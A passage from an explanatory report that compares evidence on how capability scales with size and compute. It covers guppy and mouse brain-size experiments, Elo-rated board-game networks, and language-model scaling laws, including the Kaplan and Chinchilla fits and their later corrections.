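Boussard and colleagues speculated that advanced learning depends on the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which in the large-brained guppies had grown only in proportion to the rest. The same research group later bred guppies for a larger or smaller telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. In 2023 Triki and colleagues reported that males with a larger telencephalon did better on tests of flexibility, self-control and working memory, but no better at simple conditioning. If that result holds up, the location of extra tissue matters as well as its amount, and total brain size is too crude a measure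 of the tissue that supports these abilities.

Mice offer a check in another animal. Boussard and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Elias in which mice bred for larger brains beat small-brained mice at reversal learning. More recent experiments have changed particular cells or genes:

- Han and colleagues (2013) transplanted human glial progenitors into newborn mice. These cells develop into glia, which support neurons and influence their signals. The mice grew up to learn faster on several tasks, while mice that received mouse cells did not.
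- Xing and colleagues (2021) gave mice *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans that makes the precursors of neurons divide more. The adults had a larger neocortex, with more neurons in its upper layers, and adapted better when a memory task changed. They were also less anxious.

The glial experiment improved learning by changing the kind of cell and was not meant to add neurons, so it shows the effect of a better design more than the effect of a larger brain. The *ARHGAP11B* experiment did add neurons, but it also changed anxiety, which raises the same difficulty as the guppies' change in temperament.

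Neves and colleagues compared ordinary mice, which had not been bred for brain size, and found no correlation between the number of neurons in any brain region they examined and performance on a battery of tests. Caspar and colleagues cite this result alongside the guppy work and describe the evidence within species as equivocal. Both findings can be right, because noise in individual scores can hide a weak relation that shows up in the averages of lines bred to differ.

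### How much of a curve 15% can reveal

In the guppy experiments, fish from lines bred for larger brains do better on some tasks. This supports a positive relationship between brain size and performance on those tasks, but provides very little evidence about its slope and almost none about its functional form.

In the maze experiment, the large-brained males had brains 13.8% larger than those of the small-brained males and finished about 1.8 times as fast. A power law through those two averages has an exponent of 4.7. By that rule, a guppy with a brain ten times as heavy would be 47,000 times as fast and would finish the maze in a thousandth of a second. The averages are also imprecise enough that moving each by one standard error gives exponents from 1.3 to 8.6. In serial reversal, by contrast, brain size made no detectable difference to how performance changed from one reversal to the next.

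Adding a third group between these two would hardly help find the shape of the curve. For a fish with a brain midway between the two groups' average sizes, a straight line and a logarithmic curve predict maze times that differ by about 0.6 seconds. The standard error of each group's average time was 14 seconds, so it would take tens of thousands of fish to tell the two apart.

Even the fifth-generation gap of 15.4% is only 0.06 orders of magnitude. Mammal brains vary in mass about 100,000-fold, according to *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*. That is five orders of magnitude, or about 80 times the guppy gap on a logarithmic scale.

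A stronger experiment would need a much wider range of brain sizes, with several sizes represented, including unselected fish. The gap between the guppy lines grew by about 3% per generation. At that rate, one line would have twice the brain mass of the other after 24 generations and ten times the mass after 80. Wild guppies have two or three generations a year, so a twofold gap might take about ten years. The gap would probably start to grow more slowly before then, as the useful genetic variation ran out and larger brains required more energy.

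Researchers could test whether linked genes explain the result by crossing the large-brained and small-brained lines and breeding the mixed descendants for several generations. Genes that are merely near one another on a chromosome would gradually separate. If the fish with larger brains still learned better, chance linkage would be a much less likely explanation, though a single gene might still affect brain size and learning independently. Enlarging the brain by a second method, such as editing a different gene, would help test that possibility. Researchers should also weigh the brain of every fish they test, which Boussard and colleagues did not do, and give both sexes the same set of tasks, chosen in advance.

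A curve measured in guppies, even over a wide range of brain sizes, might not hold for other animals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and asked for similar work in mammals such as mice, because larger brains may involve different trade-offs in different species.

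## Game-playing programs trained at many sizes

A programmer can make a neural network a thousand times larger by changing a few settings, whereas breeding guppies with a tenfold difference in brain mass would take decades. Board games suit this kind of experiment because the design and training method can stay the same at every size, and the finished programs can play one another to show which is stronger. Small games also take little computing power to train on, so one person can train hundreds of programs. For some games, a separate program plays perfectly, so the researcher can compare each trained program with the best possible play.

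Most of this work uses AlphaZero, a method that the AI company DeepMind developed for learning chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. A neural network estimates from a position who will win and which moves are promising. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The program plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeats.

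### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A and B have ratings rA and rB, then A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 1,800 should score 0.76 against one rated 1,600, which means winning about three games in four if there are no draws. A gap of 400 points gives 91%. The same gap predicts the same result anywhere on the scale, so Elo is an interval scale, with a unit that comes from the chance of winning.

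Each rating is calculated from a quantity called strength, which, unlike the rating, has a true zero. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to strength and a single draw picks the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one 75% of the time. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, then the rating grows logarithmically with compute, and strength grows as a power law whose exponent is that number divided by 400. The win rate against one fixed opponent levels off at 100%. The same set of games can therefore fit any of the three functional forms from the start of the report, depending on which measure is plotted.

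### Hex on seven boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He capped the compute for each training run at 10^12 FLOP on the smallest board, rising to 10^17 on the largest. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, played the snapshots for each board size against one another, and recorded the best rating for each amount of compute.

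On every board, playing strength stays at the level of random play when training compute is low, then rises by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until it levels off at perfect play. By Jones's fitted equations, the rise on the 9×9 board spans a little under four orders of magnitude of compute. A program trained with ten times its opponent's compute should win about 95% of games on that board if both are within that range.

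Jones summarised the slope by saying that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time (500 points per tenfold actually gives 70%). He noticed a similar pattern in a very simple game, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time, and one with ten times as many has an advantage of exactly 400 Elo points. Jones suggested that winning at Hex might likewise depend on having a larger pool of strategies, but admitted that the similarity could be a coincidence. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of AI agents based on language models, uses 400 points per tenfold as a benchmark for compute spent on a task, since a system that gains less would do better to make independent attempts and keep the best.

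Jones also fitted the curve to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank roughly exponentially as he included more small boards. The studies of animal intelligence offer no comparable test. Jones's test was fairly easy, though, because he had results for all the boards when he chose the form of the curve. He also found that a smooth S-shaped curve fitted the 2,800 snapshots as well as a straight climb with sharp corners, so even this much data did not determine the form. He chose the straight climb because its constants were easier to interpret.

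Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. An 11×11 board should therefore need about 50 times as much compute as a 9×9 board. Jones could not have checked this in the same way, because MoHex, the program he used as a perfect opponent, plays perfectly only on boards up to 9×9.

### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied how playing strength depends on the number of parameters. They used Connect Four, in which players drop tokens into a grid to make a line of four, and Pentago, in which players try to make a line of five, rotating a quarter of the board after each move. They trained networks of many sizes, six of each, until further training brought little improvement.

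In both games, playing strength followed a power law in the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Ten times the parameters added about 350 Elo points, and a network with twice its opponent's parameters should score about 65%. The power law failed only near perfect play. In Connect Four, the networks past that point were within 10 Elo points of a solver that can find the best move in any position. In Pentago, they had reached the level of a nearly perfect benchmark player.

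Strength also followed a power law in training compute when the network was the best size for the amount of compute. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is less than half of what Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It might come from the games, or from Jones making his larger networks deeper as well as wider. A forecaster who measured the slope in one simple board game and applied it to another could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

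The two exponents determine the best network size for a given amount of compute. If strength grows as N^0.88 with the number of parameters N and as C^0.55 with compute C, then the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62, and the sizes of the best networks matched this prediction. Neumann and Gros extrapolated this relationship to DeepMind's much larger programs for Go and chess and found that those networks may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. They cautioned that those games are far more complex and that DeepMind used a different type of network.

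The result depends heavily on measuring strength by play. When Neumann and Gros tested the Connect Four networks on positions that the solver had labelled, the error in predicting the winner hardly changed with size, although the networks' ratings spanned more than 1,000 points.

### When larger networks played worse

The same researchers also tried Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from pits. The programs played better as their networks grew, up to a point, and then played worse. A large network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the decline had to come from the training. At first the researchers suspected the way the program encoded the board.

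Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different cause. Oware programs trained with other settings got higher ratings, so the large networks had not reached perfect play. In both games pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which then appear very often in the training data. The larger Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller ones but were worse at openings, where the choice of move matters far more. The largest network's error on openings fell early in training and then rose again. The explanation is still tentative, and simply removing late positions from the data doesn't solve the problem.

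Size is also no guide to strength when networks differ in design. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a chess network with only 2.5 million parameters, which its developers trained to show that a small network with a better way of representing positions can beat much larger networks that use a simpler one.

### Training longer or thinking longer

AlphaZero programs use compute in training and again at every move, when they search. Jones varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move and found that more of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other. Ten times as much training compute let a program reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the compute at each move, so a program that needed to search 300 positions per move should then need about 20. This trade-off ends at one position per move, because the search can't be reduced any further.

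Jones was surprised, because a search uses very little compute compared with training. He reasoned that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a chess network with 6.3 million parameters had a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gain averages about 320 points per tenfold increase in searches, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it was steady. In Jones's data, each snapshot's rating levelled off as the search grew.

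Search also affects which network plays best. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four network the same compute per move, the larger ones could run fewer searches, and beyond a certain size they no longer played better. So anyone forecasting the effect of ten times as much compute has to specify whether the program uses it in training or while choosing moves.

### Single-player games at a hundred times the compute

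AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one-player games, a program's average score can jump or stall as it learns, so Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with the least compute that any network in the family needs to reach it. On that scale, performance followed a power law in network size and in the amount of interaction with the game. Because this measure is itself an amount of compute, the law doesn't predict what score a larger program will get. They also varied the horizon of a toy task and found that this mostly changed the power law's coefficient and had little effect on the exponent. This modestly supports Cotra's treatment of horizon length as a simple multiplier.

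Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, solved the problem by turning single-player games into contests. Two programs play the same 1,024 levels separately, and the higher score wins each level. The researchers did this for Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. They fitted a line to programs trained with 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and tested it at 10^18 and 10^19. The average score was much harder to predict than the rating, and in Craftax a logarithmic curve didn't fit even the original data.

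The table compares the slopes. The last column is the expected score of a program with ten times its opponent's training compute.

| Game | Researchers | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 500 | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 78% |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 80% |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 78% |

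At 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest programs in the fit, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games, which is a good result for an extrapolation that far. The last tenfold increase in compute looks less impressive on its own. From 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, programs of the recommended size gained 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax, where the line predicted 224. The Craftax curve may be starting to level off, or the settings for the largest run may have been slightly wrong. The best program achieved only 54% of what is possible in Craftax, so the game itself wasn't the limit.

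Zheng and colleagues also found a small reversal in Craftax. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3×10^14, and beat it again at 10^15. In the middle of this range, the programs were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fights they no longer needed. The researchers suspect that swapping one skill for another requires no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from the additional practice it could fit into the same amount of computing. They doubt that one scaling law holds for all such games.

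### What a rating leaves out

An Elo rating describes a player's results against a particular pool of opponents. It assumes that a player who usually beats B, where B usually beats C, will beat C by a predictable margin. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Jones checked for the problem by rating every program against a single top player. The resulting curve was noisier but had the same form, with a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 510 in his main fit. Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four networks using only games against weakened versions of the solver and got almost the same exponent as before. The pattern is therefore real, but the slope depends somewhat on the opponents.

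The contests between single-player programs can also exaggerate small differences in skill. A program that scored one point more than its rival on every level would win every comparison and be rated far higher, even though the two were almost equally good.

The game also determines where the curve levels off, because no amount of compute can improve on perfect play. A very small network plays perfectly on a 3×3 board, and larger boards take more compute to reach the plateau. Neither the plateau in Hex nor the straight climb before it is therefore evidence about whether intelligence levels off. Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. Chess programs may keep getting stronger for many more orders of magnitude, but the extra strength makes no difference against a human.

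Each of these networks also learns just one game. It can practise as often as the programmer likes, and the rules determine exactly who has won. A scientist or a manager rarely has either advantage. Human players have Elo ratings too, so one can express a program's progress in standard deviations of human skill, but that would still measure only skill at that game.

### Would a doubled brain need a 60-year childhood?

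Claudius Gros, the physicist who worked on the Connect Four study, suggests in *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) that these laws might explain why human brains aren't larger. He starts from the rule that training compute grows as the square of network size. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would need four times as long, or 60 years. It would end up more capable, but Gros expects its owner to lag behind other people for the first 40 or 50 years, so natural selection would probably not favour it. He offers this as a hypothesis and adds that the brain's energy use may have been the limit instead.

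The calculation assumes that all the extra compute must come from extra time. But Gros defines training compute as the total of all resources, including chips as well as time, and a brain with twice as many neurons has the equivalent of twice as many chips. Herculano-Houzel's estimate implies that neurons use about the same energy whatever the size of the brain. If so, twice as many neurons can presumably do twice as much computation per second, and four times the compute takes only twice as long, or 30 years.

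The square rule isn't well established for these programs either. It resembles a common rule for language models, that size and training data should grow in equal proportion. But in Connect Four and Pentago, the best size grew as about C^0.62, where C is compute, so compute grew as size to the power 1.6. In Starpilot and Craftax, the best size grew as about C^0.44 (counting size as compute per observation), so compute grew as size to the power 2.3. The table applies each rule to a doubling of brain size.

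| Source of the rule | Compute needed | Childhood, if only time increases | Childhood, if computing speed also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 3.0 times | 45 years | 23 years |
| Gros's square rule | 4 times | 60 years | 30 years |
| Starpilot and Craftax | 4.9 times | 74 years | 37 years |

Even the last column may not be the right one for comparing children. These rules are for dividing a fixed budget between a larger network and more practice, and they don't show how long a larger network takes to catch up with a smaller one. A child has no such budget to divide, and two children of the same age have had about the same amount of experience whatever the size of their brains. The fair comparison is therefore between networks that have seen the same number of positions. Neumann and Gros made that comparison in 2022 and found that larger networks consistently played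 better. On that evidence, the child with the doubled brain would be ahead from early on.

Gros writes that he expects a long lag because performance stays fairly flat for most of training and rises quickly only towards the end. His earlier paper with Neumann describes nearly the opposite for DeepMind's programs, which improved very little in the late stages.

Applying the laws to brains also requires assuming that a brain learns as these networks do, that it starts out knowing nothing, and that learning is what takes 15 years. But babies may be born with a good deal built in, and a child's body also has to grow. Chimpanzees provide a rough check. A human brain is about 3.75 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, so if training time grew as the square of size, a human childhood would be 14 times as long as a chimpanzee's. A chimpanzee would then finish learning at about 13 months, but at that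 age chimpanzees still depend on their mothers' milk.

Differences among people don't fit the idea well either. Under the square rule, a brain 10% larger than average would take about 18 years to train instead of 15, so children with larger brains should be somewhat behind at age 11. In the Aberdeen sample described earlier, people with larger brains had scored slightly higher at that age. The sample was small, and adult brain volume is an imperfect guide to a child's, but a long lag would tend to produce the opposite correlation.

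## Language models trained at many sizes

Language models learn by predicting text, so a single measure of performance covers almost everything people write about. To predict the next line of a proof, a recipe or a quarrel, a model has to learn something about each. Developers have also paid for many experiments on how these models scale, because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once and want to know beforehand how well it will perform.

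### One design at many sizes

In a controlled sweep, researchers train one design many times, choosing how many parameters each model has and how much text it is trained on. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers this way. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design. The models in the sweep had 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

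The vertical axis was the loss. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%. Unlike an IQ score, the loss doesn't depend on how people's scores are distributed. It can't fall to zero because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

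Training compute is about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor of 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, plus about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. Experimenters can therefore keep compute fixed while training larger models on fewer tokens. Hoffmann's team did this at nine levels of compute, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP. At each level, models of intermediate size had the lowest loss, because smaller models had too few parameters to benefit from all their text and larger ones were trained on too little.

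They then fitted one equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite text.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2×10^20 FLOP. The second term is 0.35 and the third is 0.54, so the loss is 2.58. Ten times the compute allows 3.16 times as many parameters and tokens, which reduces the terms to 0.24 and 0.39 and the loss to 2.32. The typical probability of the right token rises from 7.6% to 9.8%. The avoidable part of the loss, everything above the floor, falls by about 30%, and the next tenfold increase would remove about 30% of what remains, so the loss again follows the levelling-off form.

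The equation also gives the best way to divide compute between parameters and tokens. At the optimum, a 1% increase in either must lower the loss by the same amount, since otherwise shifting compute from one to the other would lower it further. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where C is compute. Hoffmann's team got an exponent of 0.46 this way and 0.49 to 0.50 from two more direct methods. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. At the scale they cared about, this meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

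They tested this on a model far larger than any in the sweep. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine levels, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

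This was a real prediction about a larger system. The result confirmed that Gopher was too large for its data, but did much less to confirm the constants in the equation. Hoffmann's team had only these two comparable runs at full scale, and Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In a cleaner comparison at 10^21 FLOP, with matched settings, the smaller model also won.

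### The earlier rule and why it was wrong

Gopher was too large because its developers followed the general practice of the time, which owed much to an earlier study of models of many sizes. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. That range covers more than six orders of magnitude, more than brain mass does across all mammals.

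Kaplan's team fitted power laws with no floor on the loss. With the best use of compute, C, the loss fell as C^(−0.050), so ten times the compute lowered it by 11%. The best model size grew as C^0.73. By this rule, a developer with a thousand times the compute should make the model 155 times as large but train it on only 6.5 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann's rule multiplies each by 32. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann's team estimated that a model of that size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion.

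Kaplan's team knew that their equations couldn't hold indefinitely. When they extended the laws, the loss predicted from compute eventually fell below the lowest loss that the slowly growing amount of training data allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, so at least one law had to fail by then. Gopher's training run already used close to that much compute. The contradiction gave developers a reason not to extrapolate the laws far, but they couldn't tell from it which law was wrong.

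Hoffmann's team blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each step of training changes the parameters. Developers usually reduce it as training goes on, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every length of training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started from settings like Kaplan's and made one correction at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each correction, on one of their two datasets.

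| Correction | Exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decline in learning rate to the length of training | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each size, with no decline | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's own figure was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

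The last layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, more than a small model should have trained on in total. A batch is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. Large batches also hurt small models, because they finished training after only a few hundred adjustments. The schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed made little difference.

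These faults tilted the line because they were worse for small models than for large ones. The uncorrected data still fitted a power law almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.999, slightly better than the 0.997 for the corrected data. A researcher looking only at the fit would have had no reason to suspect an error.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's team hadn't counted the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can use. These make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but only 1% of one with 10 billion. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's equation to generate artificial results for models in Kaplan's size range, counting parameters as Kaplan's team had. A power law fitted to these results had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the underlying relation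 in that range wasn't a power law. They attributed most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted, whereas in Porian's experiments the training settings mattered about as much.

Some errors in the horizontal axis don't change the exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, yet the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with any of the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor didn't change the exponents, but adding a fixed number to every count did, and so did overstating the counts of large models relative to small ones. Likewise, missing a tenth of the neurons in every species doesn't change the exponent for brains, but a method that misses a larger share in large brains than in small ones gets the exponent wrong.

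### Errors in the fit itself

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that Hoffmann's equation gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper gave about 20. The original data weren't public, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour.

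Besiroglu and his co-authors found two mistakes in the paper by Hoffmann's team. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, a small change that matters when a number as large as a hundred billion tokens is raised to that power. In the example above, the unrounded constants give a loss of 2.53 instead of 2.58, a difference of about a fifth of the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute. The software that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made further improvements look negligible. The same mistake produced a far too narrow uncertainty range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and his co-authors calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

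The new fit has E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The table compares the losses from the unrounded 2022 constants and the refitted ones, all at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training FLOP | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2×10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
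| 70 billion | 5.9×10^23 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 7 trillion | 5.9×10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The two fits predict similar losses in the middle of the data but different losses outside it. The 2022 constants predict that a model with 54 times Chinchilla's compute would reach a loss of 1.817, which is lower than the refitted constants allow at any amount of compute. That much compute is about 3×10^25 FLOP, not far above outside estimates for GPT-4, so the predictions differ for models that developers were already building in 2023. Both fits used the same hundreds of controlled runs. The studies of primates and people cover far fewer resource levels or a far narrower range, and their measurements are noisier.

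The refitted curve may not be final either. Hoffmann's team found that straight lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs had different slopes, which suggests that the true relation bends in a way the equation doesn't allow.

### From loss to ability

People value language models for their performance on useful tasks rather than for their loss. Kaplan's team ended their paper by asking whether a steadily falling loss would improve that performance. They compared the falling loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't show which technologies produced it.

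On some tasks, early language models scored near zero up to a certain size and then improved abruptly, a pattern researchers called emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. If a sum has a five-token answer and earns credit only when every token is right, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59% as accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose steadily with model size instead of jumping. More than 92% of the reported jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

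This explains how loss can follow a smooth law while performance on a task improves suddenly. The sudden gains still matter, because someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with four correct digits out of five. To predict them, a forecaster would have to know both the loss at which accuracy per token becomes high enough and the number of tokens that must all be right.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that debates about scoring overlook what makes an ability emergent. He considers an ability emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and can't be worked out from its individual neurons, as with complex systems in physics and biology. Language models may well have such abilities, but this definition concerns how an ability relates to a network's parts, so the ability could improve smoothly, suddenly or anywhere in between as models grow.

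Another difficulty, besides scoring, is that task performance doesn't always change predictably as loss improves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined published data and found a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, performance jumped, got worse or moved erratically. A seemingly minor change, such as measuring loss on a different validation text, could alter the pattern.

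Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category that DeepMind tested, and it answered more questions correctly in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Chance could explain the first three results, because those subjects have only a hundred or so questions each. Still, many people would consider the abstract reasoning in college mathematics and formal logic central to intelligence, and a forecast from the loss alone would have got both results wrong.

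People who forecast the scores directly haven't done much better. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla had already exceeded that score by March 2022.

### Training on problems and thinking for longer

After a model has learned to predict text, developers now usually train it further by reinforcement learning, often on mathematics or programming problems with answers that a computer can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time studying how the share of correct answers grows with this kind of compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

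R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score before this training and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times Cmid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well, though a doubling is a short extrapolation. Some changes to the method only helped a model approach its ceiling faster, while others raised the ceiling, as did starting from a larger model. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. Like perfect play in Hex, it is not evidence that intelligence levels off.

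Models can also use more compute on a question by writing out many steps of reasoning before answering. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested this on a puzzle in which two of up to 16 variables determine an outcome by a logical rule, and the model has to find the pair from a list of trials. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer immediately, it failed almost as soon as the puzzles grew beyond the smallest size. It did much better when it could write out its reasoning, except on rules where the outcome depends on whether the two variables match. DeepSeek R1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, stayed near 100% accuracy on every rule.

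V3 had the same parameters and training compute in both conditions, but it would appear at two very different heights on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### Why released models aren't a controlled series

The models that companies have released cover many more orders of magnitude than any one sweep, but each new model usually differs from the last in design, training text, reinforcement learning and compute used per answer, as well as in size. Trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, mix all of these changes together. A scaling curve built from released models would also rely mostly on outside estimates for its horizontal axis.

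Even models of one design may not lie on one curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect millions of users often train a smaller model on far more text, because it is cheaper to run. The refitted equation gives a loss of 2.29 for a model with 3.2 billion parameters trained at that ratio with 1.2×10^21 FLOP. With the same compute, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a loss of 2.33. The smaller model is a sensible choice for a developer with many users, but it looks like slower progress on a graph of loss against training compute.

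Better algorithms are the hardest confounder to remove. Researchers estimate their effect by fitting a curve to many published models, with compute and release date as inputs. The resulting figures, such as Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency triples each year, can therefore include the effects of anything else that improved over time, such as the quality of training data.

An earlier estimate put the gain from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In a 2025 paper, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that gain with experiments. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could explain a factor of less than 10. Innovations measured by other researchers added less than another factor of 10, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

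Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Transformers had a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs, the design they replaced, so their advantage was modest in small models and grew with compute. The move from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's also helps more at larger scales. The refitted equation implies that a smaller model trained on more text could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Including these effects, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a factor of 6,930. That total relies on extrapolating curves from small models to the largest ones, which carries the risks illustrated by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's fits.

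If this is right, a developer whose compute had stayed at 2012 levels would have gained less than a hundredfold in efficiency from eleven years of other people's algorithmic improvements. Multiplying growth in compute by growth in efficiency, as is usual, would then attribute to algorithms gains that appeared only because compute also grew.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the best models, training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Among weaker models, algorithms and company-specific methods mattered much more, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute. The result for the best models would be expected if leading developers use mostly the same methods and differ mainly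 in budget. It doesn't show that compute produced 80% to 90% of the progress over those years, because methods that every leading developer adopted can't explain differences among them. The study also relies on estimates of training compute for companies that don't publish it.

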